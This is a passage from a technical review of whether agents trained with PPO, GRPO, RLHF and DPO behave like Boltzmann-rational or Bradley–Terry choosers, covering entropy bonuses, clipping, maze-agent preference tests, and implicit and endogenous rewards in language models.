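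The curve doesn't carry over to other recipes. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, raising ε_high and raising ε_low gave almost the same average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks, 43.96% and 43.90%, but the final entropies differed by a factor of 34. Since the best-fitting β of a soft-optimal model depends only on the average reward, a model that rewards correct answers would give both agents nearly the same β and predict nearly the same behaviour, so it must be badly wrong about at least one of them. (The argument is approximate, since answers vary in length.)

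*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports similar mismatches in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but the models trained with it still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in a standard mathematics benchmark.

### Measurements on control agents

All of these experiments used language models. The most detailed measurements for a control agent come from *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They trained PPO agents to walk using a simulated leg model with 80 muscles, with ten passes per batch, ε = 0.2, three random seeds and about 145 million steps. The policy was a normal distribution squashed by tanh, whose standard deviation was the same in every state.

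The entropy of a normal distribution is the logarithm of its standard deviation σ plus a constant. An entropy bonus computed before squashing, as in many programs, pushes ln σ up at a constant rate and has no effect on the mean. A bonus computed after squashing also pulls the mean away from the limits. One experiment compared both versions at α = 0.001 against no bonus, and measured how many muscle commands fell within 5% of a limit.

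| Entropy bonus | Commands near a limit |
|---|---|
| Before squashing | 71.4% |
| None | 29.8% |
| After squashing | 18.8% |

So even a bonus of 0.001 can strongly affect the final policy, and a line of code that many papers don't report can reverse its effect. An observer who attributes the commands near the limits to the reward would infer that the first agent's reward favors full muscle activation much more than the third's does, although all three agents had the same reward.

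In an earlier version that clipped actions to the allowed range instead of squashing them, 82% of the action means lay outside the range. With clipping, many raw actions produce the same muscle command, so the log-odds between them are not evidence about preferences. The tester should add up the probability of all raw actions clipped to the same limit.

A shared σ also makes β vary between states, regardless of training. Suppose the policy's mean is the best action, and an action at distance d from it has a value lower by kd²/2. The log-odds of the best action over the other are d²/(2σ²), so the fitted β is 1/(kσ²). With σ = 0.5, β is 4 in a state where precision matters little (k = 1) and 0.04 in a state where it matters 100 times more. The agent therefore appears least rational in the states where mistakes lose the most value. He and colleagues didn't fit β, but the shared σ is part of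 the policy's design, so β varies this way whenever value falls roughly with the square of the distance from the best action.

For PPO agents in games, there appear to be no published measurements of how log-odds depend on action gaps.

### Confidence that depends on visits

With discrete actions, the network's action distribution can be more concentrated in some states than in others, but the concentration partly reflects how often training visited each state. In Park and colleagues' formulas for a tabular policy, each state's update is proportional to its number of visits, for both the ordinary and the natural gradient.

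For example, suppose two states each offer two actions with a gap of 0.5, and training visits the second state a hundredth as often as the first, giving training times of 10 and 1,000 respectively. Starting from even odds, the ordinary gradient gives log-odds of 1.9 in the second state and 6.9 in the first, so the fitted β is 3.7 and 14. In Park and colleagues' version of the natural gradient, β is proportional to visits and would differ by a factor of 100. A network shares parameters between states, which should narrow the difference.

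This is an inference from the update rule, and so far only indirect measurements support it. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell on all kinds of prompts, but more on mathematics prompts, the only kind used in training. That fits the prediction, but they didn't measure the action gaps, which may differ between mathematics prompts and the others. Fitting β state by state would test the inference directly.

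GRPO also makes β vary between prompts, even if everything else is equal, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half of the answers to a prompt are correct and 0.22 if 5% are correct. The same difference in reward therefore counts 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt.

### Good actions with almost no probability

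The ordinary gradient can also drive apart the probabilities of equally good actions. Suppose two actions earn a reward of 1 and a third earns 0, with starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The two good actions have the same advantage, but the first is more common, so its logit grows faster. When the agent succeeds 93% of the time, it takes the first action 6 times as often as the second. At 98% the ratio is 11 to 1, and it keeps growing. From the 11 to 1 ratio, an observer who assumes β = 10 would infer that the second action is worth 0.24 less than the first. With exact natural gradients the ratio would stay at 2 to 1, so the observer would still wrongly infer a difference, but it wouldn't grow.

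That calculation uses exact gradients. With sampled gradients, the early lead depends partly on luck, because the good action the agent tries first is reinforced first. Clipping then limits how quickly the other good actions can catch up. With an upper bound of 1.2 on the probability ratio, an action with probability 0.001 needs about 26 batches to reach 0.1 if each batch moves it just to the bound, and it gains nothing directly from batches that don't contain it. Different random seeds should then produce agents that strongly favour different actions, whereas a real difference in value would lead most runs to favour the same action.

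Nobody seems to have measured the probabilities of near-optimal actions directly, but several indirect results agree. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with and without the upper clipping bound. Removing the bound barely changed average accuracy, from 38.0% to 38.2%, but raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%. The model trained without the bound had kept more alternative ways of reaching a correct answer.

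Jin and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both rose after GRPO, and the difference between them shrank. The trained model was more accurate and more confident, but its confidence was a weaker sign of whether an answer was correct. A softmax likelihood, by contrast, assumes that more confident choices reflect larger differences in value.

### The entropy coefficient and the fitted temperature

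At the fixed point of the one-step entropy bonus, β equals 1/α. How close an agent gets to it depends on how long it trains. For natural policy gradient in a single state, the log-odds between two actions with a gap g grow at a rate of g − α × (log-odds). Starting from even odds, after a training time t the fitted β is

β(t) = (1 − e^(−αt)) / α.

While αt is small, β is approximately t, so it depends on the training time and hardly on the coefficient α. With α = 0.01, β is 9.5 at t = 10, 63 at t = 100 and 95 at t = 300, and it approaches 100 as t grows. With α = 0.001, β is 95 at t = 100, compared with 100 with no bonus.

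Measurements on language models are consistent with this. In *CE-GPPO*, GRPO runs with no entropy bonus and with a bonus coefficient of α = 0.001 both ended with an entropy of about 0.06. At α = 0.003, entropy rose uncontrollably and performance fell substantially. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also found that the bonus's effect depends strongly on the coefficient and the training data, so a good coefficient is hard to choose in advance.

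The size of the vocabulary probably explains why the useful range is so narrow. Suppose 150,000 other tokens are all worse than the best one by the same gap. At the fixed point, the best token has more than half of the probability only if the gap exceeds α ln 150,000, or 0.036 at α = 0.003. In many positions the gap is smaller than that, because the model can recover from a wrong token. A policy at the fixed point may therefore produce near-gibberish, in which case a language model that still works well has stopped far short of that point.

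An agent with four actions doesn't have this problem. Its best action keeps more than half the probability as long as the gap to each of the others is more than 1.1α, so it can train with a much larger coefficient and still perform well.

A softmax could therefore plausibly fit some PPO agents well. A good fit is most likely for an agent that has few actions, trains with an α not far below the typical action gap, and continues until αt is at least 3. At αt = 3, only 5% of any early lead remains under the natural gradient. Near the fixed point the average update is close to zero, so ratios stay near 1 and clipping rarely interferes. The policy then fits a softmax of Q^π, not of Q*.

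The policy converges more slowly in states the agent rarely visits. Under the ordinary gradient, it also converges more slowly for rare actions, because the entropy bonus raises an action's logit in proportion to the action's probability. With α = 0.01, an action that is as good as the best one but whose probability has fallen to 0.001 takes a training time of about 10,000 to reach 0.003.

A tester can check convergence by fitting β at successive checkpoints. β should rise and then level off at 1/α, measured in the units of the algorithm's advantages. Many PPO implementations divide the advantages in each batch by their standard deviation, so in units of reward β should level off at 1/(α × standard deviation). If that standard deviation shrinks as the agent improves, β in units of reward keeps rising even though α is constant. If β levels off at different values in frequently and rarely visited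 states, the agent as a whole hasn't reached the fixed point, and estimates of its preferences that assume a single temperature will be wrong in at least some of those states.

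## Modelling which goal an agent reaches instead of which action it takes

PPO doesn't tie the log-odds of single actions to their values, but an observer may only need to predict where the agent ends up. Suppose an agent picks one of two objects with softmax probabilities at the start of an episode, then walks to it, taking a random step a tenth of the time. Its steps don't fit a softmax, just as an epsilon-greedy agent's don't, but the object it reaches still does, provided it recovers from its missteps.

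### One score per goal

The coarser model gives each goal g a score v(g) and makes the choice between two goals logistic:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Elo chess ratings use the same model, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. The scores already include β, so there is no separate temperature to estimate.

Since the log-odds are differences between scores, they have to add up across any three goals:

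log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that, conversely, one score per goal reproduces all the probabilities if every triple obeys this rule. When some pairs are missing from the data, the condition applies to longer cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons.

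This requirement is much stronger than a consistent ranking. If an agent prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, its choice between A and C could support several different models.

| Assumption | Probability of A over C |
|---|---|
| Consistent ranking | Above 50% |
| One score per goal, plus independent noise from any one distribution | At least 75% |
| The same, with normally distributed noise | 86.5% |
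| Logistic choice | 85.7% |

The last two are too close to tell apart in most data, as Hamilton and colleagues also note.

An agent may also reach neither goal. The natural extension is to treat "neither" as a third option with a score of zero and take a softmax over all three. This softmax satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available, so the odds of reaching goal A rather than neither must be the same whatever the other goal is.

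### The maze experiment

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested this model on 298 PPO agents. The agents learned from images to walk through random 8-by-8 mazes to a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave −0.1. Twelve agents trained on a single goal, and 96 trained on one goal and then a second, with 3 million steps per stage. The other 190 trained with distractor objects that did not affect the reward. The entropy coefficient was 0.01 throughout.

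Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps. The 24 test objects included a colour and two shapes that never marked a goal in training. They make 276 pairs, and each agent had 100 episodes per pair. The training reward did not specify most of these choices, so they could have been inconsistent.

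The model could fail this test, because its 24 scores have only 23 free differences to account for 276 log-odds. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, rotating the held-out quarter. Among held-out pairs, excluding those with a split closer than 55 to 45, the scores predicted the agent's preferred object 89.7% of the time. The average KL divergence was 0.051 nats, against 0.142 for a uniform guess. The average total variation distance was 0.092, so the predicted probability was off by an average of about 9 percentage points.

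They also fitted all the data with "neither" as a third outcome. The best set of scores for each agent left 0.092 nats per pair, compared with 0.368 for a uniform guess over the three outcomes. No other Boltzmann model of this kind could do better, since every agent had its own score for every object.

### How much of the misfit is noise

Even a perfect model would show some divergence, because 100 episodes give only rough frequencies. For n episodes and k outcomes, 2n times the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the true probabilities tends to a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, as *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) proves. The mean of that distribution is k − 1, so

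expected KL ≈ (k − 1) / (2n) = 2 / 200 = 0.01 nats.

This is an estimate, because the formula is exact only in the limit of many episodes. But the measured misfit is 0.092 nats, nine times as large, averaged over 82,000 combinations of agent and pair, so chance can't explain the difference of about 0.08 nats. The model still achieves roughly 77% of the improvement a perfect model could make over a uniform guess (0.276 out of 0.358).

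Part of the misfit probably comes from predicting whether the agent reaches either object. The three-way KL is the error in predicting "neither" plus the error in predicting which object the agent reaches, weighted by how often it reaches one. If the error in predicting which object is about as large as the held-out 0.051, at least 0.04 nats must come from predicting "neither". An agent stuck behind a wall fails however much it favours the object on the other side, and one score per object can't represent that.

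### Direction is easier than probability

A model that gives A a 90% probability when the agent chooses A 60% of the time gets the direction right, but its predictions still have a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. High directional accuracy therefore supports a ranking, but only weakly supports the logistic formula.

An agent that isn't Boltzmann-rational could match the reported KL and beat the reported accuracy. Suppose an agent has a strict ranking of the 24 objects and always heads for the better of two, but accidentally touches the other one first in 20% of episodes. The log-odds for the better object are then ln 4 in every pair. This violates the triple rule, which requires A to beat C by ln 16 if A beats B and B beats C by ln 4 each. The best-fitting scores still predict the preferred object in every pair, with a KL of about 0.05 nats per pair. A plot of log-odds against score differences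 would reveal the poor fit.

Accidental contact at that rate is realistic. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) put an invisible object in a PPO agent's 5-by-5 mazes, and the agent stepped on it about 20% of the time on the way to its goal. They therefore treated an 80% choice rate as a full preference. Accidental contact may well be less frequent in Brown and Young's larger mazes.

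Noise also affects the accuracy figure. With 100 decisive episodes, an agent that is indifferent between two objects will split 55 to 45 or wider more than a third of the time. The test includes such pairs, and no model can predict which object the agent will reach more often with better than 50% accuracy.

### Distance can look like randomness

Brown and Young put the objects in random cells, so one is usually closer than the other. An agent that always goes to the object worth more after subtracting the cost of the walk would sometimes choose the object it values less. If it values A more than B by 0.1, and each step costs 0.1, it chooses A unless A is more than one step further away. If the difference in distance is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3 steps, the agent chooses A in about 63% of mazes. An observer who knows the value difference would see log-odds of 0.53 and infer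 β = 0.53/0.1 = 5.3, although the agent's actual β is infinite.

In mazes twice as large, with a standard deviation of 6 steps, the same agent would choose A only 57% of the time, and the difference in scores would halve. The scores would still be useful for predicting behaviour in mazes like those in the test, but they wouldn't apply to mazes of another size. Placing both objects at equal distances, or adding a distance term to the log-odds, would separate the agent's preference from the effect of the layout.

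Distance does matter for at least one similar agent. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a PPO agent trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Across 5,239 mazes where it had to choose, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time, and a logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4%.

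Straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps affect how soon the agent collects its reward. They suggest that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal of pursuing it. In that case, even the expected reward of each option wouldn't be enough to predict the choice. Their experiment has only two goals, so it can't test whether log-odds add up across triples of goals.

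### Predicting the scores from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict each agent's choices from its training history, without fitting scores to its behaviour. Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters:

1. Describe each object by its features φ, with one entry for each of four colours and six shapes.
2. Set the object's score to v = φ · Sw, where w holds the ten latent numbers and S is a matrix that controls how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how far that value spreads to other features.
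3. For each training stage, adjust w by gradient ascent to raise p + τh(p). Here p = 1/(1 + exp(−v)) is the probability of reaching the goal rather than nothing, and h(p) is the entropy of that two-way outcome. If there is a distractor, it competes with the goal in a three-way softmax.
4. Start the next stage from the w that the last one produced, and use the final scores to predict choices between objects.

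All 298 agents share S, τ and a starting value for w, for a total of 57 fitted numbers. Without a distractor, the gradient is zero when v = 1/τ, so training raises the goal's score to 1/τ and stops, moving w only in the direction set by the goal's features.

This explains why earlier goals matter. If S is the identity matrix, w starts at 0 and 1/τ is 1.43, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" 0.72 each. If the agent first trained on a red diamond, it already values "red" at 0.72, so training on the red cross adds only another 0.72, split between its two features. "Red" ends at 1.07 and "cross" at 0.36, half its value without the earlier training. Brown and Young found the same pattern in the real agents, which also kept valuing features of their first goal after a second stage that never rewarded those features. An observer who read the scores as the latest training reward would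 therefore be wrong, even if the choice model fitted perfectly.

| Model, fitted to all the data | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| Separate score for every agent and object | 0.092 |
| Separate score for every agent and feature | 0.125 |
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Latent policy gradients, last stage only | 0.204 |
| Uniform guess | 0.368 |

Adding up feature scores accounts for 0.033 nats of the error in latent policy gradients, and predicting those scores from training accounts for another 0.027. The remaining 0.092 comes from the softmax form and sampling noise, so a better theory of training could not remove it. When its shared parameters were fitted to single-stage agents alone, the method predicted two-stage agents with a KL of 0.185, about half that of a uniform guess. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method (0.153 against 0.151), so the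 data give little support to how the method models order.

Each training history has only one agent. This limits these conclusions more than the consistency result, because consistency can be tested in each agent separately. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and found a roughly even split between those that preferred a red line and those that preferred a green one. Some of what Brown and Young attribute to training history could therefore be due to the random seed, although many of their histories share features, which partly makes up for having only one agent per history. All of Brown and Young's agents also had the same network design and learned the same kind of task.

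### Two temperatures on different scales

The fitted τ is 0.698, about 70 times PPO's entropy coefficient of 0.01. The two numbers multiply different entropies, so the gap isn't evidence of extra randomness. PPO's coefficient multiplies the entropy of a choice among four moves at every step, which is traded off against advantages that depend on step costs and discounting. τ multiplies the entropy of a single outcome per episode, which is traded off against a payoff of 1 for reaching the goal.

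At the model's equilibrium, τ = 0.698 gives the goal a score of 1.43 and a success rate of 81%, while τ = 0.01 would give a score of 100 and almost no failures. If a PPO agent reached the fixed point of its entropy bonus at this lower τ, with advantages in reward units, a detour that reduced its return by 0.1 would have log-odds of 10 against it at a single junction. The agent would therefore rarely be close to indifferent between two equally good objects at different distances.

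τ is also a fitted number that has to absorb everything the simulated training leaves out. Any one training goal appears in only 23 of the 276 test pairs, so τ depends heavily on how agents treat unfamiliar objects, as well as on layout and accidental contact. Neither temperature can stand in for the other in a likelihood.

### Similar tests on other agents

There seem to be no other published tests of the triple rule on agents trained in simulators. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came close. They trained 512 agents and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, which would reduce the sampling noise in a two-way KL to about 0.0005 nats. But they looked for unusual agents and did not fit scores.

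Researchers have tested language models more often, by asking them to choose between two described outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits one score per outcome with normally distributed noise and finds that larger models have more transitive preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. The models made these choices by answering questions, and the paper's main finding is a gap between such scores and what the models do.

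Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test on seven other language models, with 50 items in each of four tasks. They tested the assumption in the second row of the table above, that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C at least as strongly as A beats B and as B beats C. This tests every choice model with one score per item and independent noise, whatever the noise distribution. They rejected the assumption in nearly all cases, and the violations remained when they held the prompt wording and option order fixed. In a moral dilemma, for example, one language model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

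They then fitted a mixture, in which the model draws one of up to five sets of scores, then chooses by a noisy logistic rule. In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single set of scores. Noise that is correlated between items can produce similar cycles, so a mixture isn't the only possible explanation. Maze agents could also behave like a mixture if some layouts trigger one goal and other layouts another, as in Mini and colleagues' experiment.

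Brown and Young have released their data, so anyone can check the triple rule directly without training anything. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) develops formal tests for cycles that carry over to the Bradley–Terry model. Running one on each agent would show whether the remaining 0.08 nats comes from a few objects or from the logistic form.

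## Language models trained with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate text and gives some answers far higher probability than others before any are rewarded. The trained model's probabilities therefore depend on both this starting point and the reward. A softmax of the reward leaves out the starting point, so fitting scores to the model's choices in this way treats them as a product of its preferences alone.

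### Reward minus a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective for a prompt x as

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ).

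Here y is a whole answer and r(x, y) is its score. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the language model from just before this stage. The penalty keeps the trained model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Papers on language models use β for the weight of the penalty, which corresponds to the temperature α. The rest of this section follows that usage, so 1/β corresponds to the rationality coefficient, and a larger β means that the reward has less influence.

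To find the best policy, let

p(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β ln(p/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

β ln Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ p ).

The divergence is zero only when π equals p, so p is the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets p as the result of a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood.

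The log-odds of two answers are now their log-odds under the reference model plus their difference in reward divided by β. An ordinary softmax is the special case in which the reference model gives every answer the same probability. In general, the log-ratio ln(π/π_ref) tracks the reward, because it equals r/β minus a constant for each prompt.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. A is a stock reply with a reward of 0, B is a better reply with a reward of 1, and β = 0.5.

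| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Trained probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | −0.49 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 1.51 |

The trained model still prefers A. An observer who fitted a softmax with the correct temperature to the raw probabilities would conclude that A is worth 0.1 more than B. The log-ratios differ by 2 in favour of B, and multiplying by β gives the true difference of 1.

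Raw log-probabilities of long answers are even more misleading. If tokens have an average log-probability of −0.3, a 400-token answer totals −120 and a 100-token answer totals −30. With β = 0.05, a reward difference of 1 shifts the log-odds by only 20, while the difference in length shifts them by 90. Most of that 90 cancels in the log-ratio.

The constant ln Z(x) differs between prompts, so log-ratios can't show whether one prompt's answer is better than another's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A single token's log-ratio reflects the value of continuing from that token as well as the token's own reward, so a token that commits the model to a good method has a high log-ratio even if the only reward comes at the end. Adding up the log-ratios of an answer's tokens cancels these intermediate values, leaving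 only the reward and the prompt's constant.

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. They fitted the answers with a softmax over a weighted sum of being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. On held-out data from commercial models, the average squared error was 0.03, against 0.06 for randomly drawn parameters, which is a weak baseline. They also fitted eight open training runs that combined two starting models, two feedback datasets, and either PPO or direct preference optimisation. The starting model appeared to affect the fitted weights more than the dataset or the algorithm did. Because the fit used raw choices, the weights mix the starting model's tendencies with what training rewarded. Fitting the change from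 the first checkpoint would separate the two.

### The implicit reward

Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward as β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z. Rafailov and colleagues call the first term the implicit reward, and they built direct preference optimisation (DPO) on it. DPO takes pairs of answers that people have compared and assumes a Bradley–Terry model with the rewards as scores. Both answers share a prompt, so ln Z cancels, and the program can train the language model directly on

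−ln σ( β × [log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the other] ),

where σ is the logistic function from that model. In the example, the model's implicit rewards differ by 1, so it predicts that people prefer B 73% of the time.

DPO fits the log-ratio to data as an estimate of people's preferences. Reinforcement learning involves no such fitting, and the log-ratio then equals the reward only if training reached the optimum. As with unrestricted rewards for other agents, the tester can't tell from the formula alone whether training fell short, and so should check the log-ratios against a known reward.

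### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, read a reward from a single model, without a reference. They treat the logits as soft Q-values and apply the inverse soft Bellman operator, which gives the earlier inversion formula without discounting:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, the values cancel again, leaving α ln π(y|x) plus a constant for the prompt. The "endogenous reward" of an answer is thus its raw log-probability, which was higher for A than for B in the example.

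The method is meant for models trained to imitate text, so this isn't a contradiction. It assumes that the people who wrote the text were soft-optimal for some reward and that the model has learned their probabilities accurately. Applying it to a model trained by reinforcement learning amounts to assuming a uniform reference model.

The assumptions are strong even for models trained to imitate people. People repeat stock phrases and common mistakes, and the method counts both as valuable. *LC-ERD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mimetic bias, because the reward measures how likely a line of reasoning is, not whether it is sound. The token-level rewards are also partly arbitrary, because the model's probabilities don't determine the value function V.

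Li and colleagues prove that the method's predicted preferences between two answers differ from the true ones by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer and ε is the largest error in any token's log-probability. This difference can't exceed 1, so for 500 tokens and α = 1, the bound is informative only if every log-probability is accurate to within 0.004.

### How well these rewards rank answers

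Li and colleagues tested the endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better than the other. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the endogenous reward picked the better answer 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of three trained reward models and 63.8% for the implicit reward of a 13-billion-parameter DPO model. Most of its advantage came from chat, where it scored 84.7% and the best trained reward model scored 71.2%. At least one trained reward model did better in mathematics, code and safety. On the hardest pairs, the endogenous reward scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

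The result is weaker evidence about imitation than it seems, because Qwen's developers had already trained that model on preferences. The inferred reward also changes with the instructions. When Li and colleagues told the model to judge academic answers, it chose correctly in 76.9% of academic pairs, but with instructions for literature and art it chose correctly in only 32.0% of them. They regard this as useful flexibility, but it also means that a finding about what a model values applies only to the prompt used.

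Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8% after it was trained on its own endogenous reward with a penalty weight of 0.01. If the reward is ln π_ref and the penalty is measured against the same model, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, which puts nearly all the probability on the answer the model already considered most likely. Some of the gain may come from this sharpening.

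Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that such sharpening pushes models towards stock phrases in creative writing. They added a term based on the log-ratio between a fine-tuned model and the model it came from, giving it less weight for tokens that were already very probable. On a literature and arts benchmark, the score rose from 63.1 after fine-tuning to 64.6 with raw log-probabilities and 67.8 with the extra term. On six mathematics benchmarks, the corresponding averages were 44.1, 48.9 and 50.2. The log-ratio added information in both cases, though raw log-probabilities accounted for most of the improvement in mathematics.

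The implicit reward also has weaknesses. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which compute a score from the language model's internal representation of the answer. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with the same preference pairs and loss.

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
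|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar to training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar to training | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In a simpler experiment, they trained models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both the explicit and the implicit models ranked the original answers perfectly. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to 2%, far worse than guessing. In their analysis, this happens because tokens compete with each other, so raising the probability of one way of agreeing can lower the probability of others. The gap remained when they left out the reference model, so the reference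 model isn't the cause.

Another of their experiments supports using the log-ratio rather than the raw probability. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, although the models couldn't generate any correct routes. Training had made correct routes more probable than they were under the reference model, but they were still extremely improbable.

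These models learned from preference pairs, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on models trained by reinforcement learning. Competition between tokens should affect those models too. A tester can check by scoring several equally rewarded paraphrases of one answer. If their log-ratios differ by 5 and β = 0.1, differences in inferred reward below about 0.5 aren't meaningful.

### Does training reach the optimum?

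The derivation also shows that the penalised reward equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ p), so a model's penalised reward falls short of the maximum by β times the model's KL divergence from the optimal policy p. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) states this result in a lemma. Apparently no one has published a measurement of this divergence for a large trained model.

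With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the optimal model raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 1/β on every prompt. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the optimal model solves it 99.6% of the time. A model that solved it 60% of the time would be at least 1.5 nats from the optimal model on that prompt.

With β = 0.01, the optimal model would almost always solve even a problem that the reference model solves once in 10³⁹ attempts. A model cannot learn from a success it never samples, so with a penalty this weak, training must stop short of this optimum on hard problems. The fitted β would then vary from prompt to prompt, depending on how often the model sampled a correct answer during training.

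The optimal model also keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the KL penalty into one part for the balance between right and wrong answers and others for the changes within each group. Changing the proportions among correct answers adds to the penalty without increasing the reward. If the reference model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra twice as often as geometry, the trained model's should too.

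Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report results that conflict with both predictions. They trained Qwen and Phi models on checkable problems with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty. In every case, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose and later dropped abruptly. They link the drop to the loss of distinct solution methods. The optimum can't be less accurate than the reference on the training problems. Test accuracy could still fall for other reasons, but a model whose accuracy has dropped this way is unlikely to be close to the optimum.

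They prove that a fixed penalty can't always prevent such concentration, but their theorem treats each solution method as a single action with its own reward. Suppose two methods are equally common in the reference model and succeed 90% and 80% of the time. With β = 0.01, treating each method's success rate as its reward gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 for the better one. If training can raise the probability of individual correct answers, the odds are only 9 to 8. The second calculation is closer if the network can learn to avoid the failed attempts within each method, and the first is closer if it can't. An observer who applies the formula to methods when it holds for answers, or the reverse, will misjudge the reward badly.

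The form of the final policy also depends on how the program applies the penalty. The standard PPO setup subtracts β times the log-ratio from the reward, so each token's advantage includes the divergence it leads to later. GRPO subtracts a divergence outside the advantages. If the program calculates this divergence token by token, it ignores later divergence, much as a one-step entropy bonus ignores later entropy, and the final policy has a different form. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that the penalty's gradient has an extra term, because the log-ratio contains the parameters being trained. That term averages to zero over the model's own samples. A program that only differentiates the log-ratio on sampled answers therefore has no effective penalty, even if its configuration file lists one.

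### Reasoning training without the penalty

Many recipes for training models to reason set the penalty weight β to zero. The objective then no longer depends on the reference model, and any policy that always gives a top-scoring answer is optimal. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that when several answers are tied, tiny changes in the reward can make such a policy change abruptly. If two correct answers earn 1 and 1.001, the optimal policy without a penalty always gives the second. With β = 0.1, the difference in reward changes their odds by only 1%. A strong preference in a model trained without the penalty is therefore weak evidence of a large difference in reward.

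In practice, training still starts from the reference model and stops after a finite time. For natural policy gradient with small, exact steps, Müller and Cayci's result gives the same optimum with 1/t in place of β, where t is the training time. The log-ratio to the starting checkpoint therefore still ranks the answers correctly, but its scale depends on t.

With the ordinary gradient, the log-ratio removes only part of the error. In the earlier example of two equally good actions, one began twice as probable as the other and ended 11 times as probable. Subtracting the starting log-odds of 0.7 from the final 2.4 leaves 1.7, which training added even though the rewards were equal. Clipping and entropy collapse can add further differences of this kind. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much of the 1.7 is due to chance, but not how much comes from the unequal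 starting probabilities, because every run shares them.

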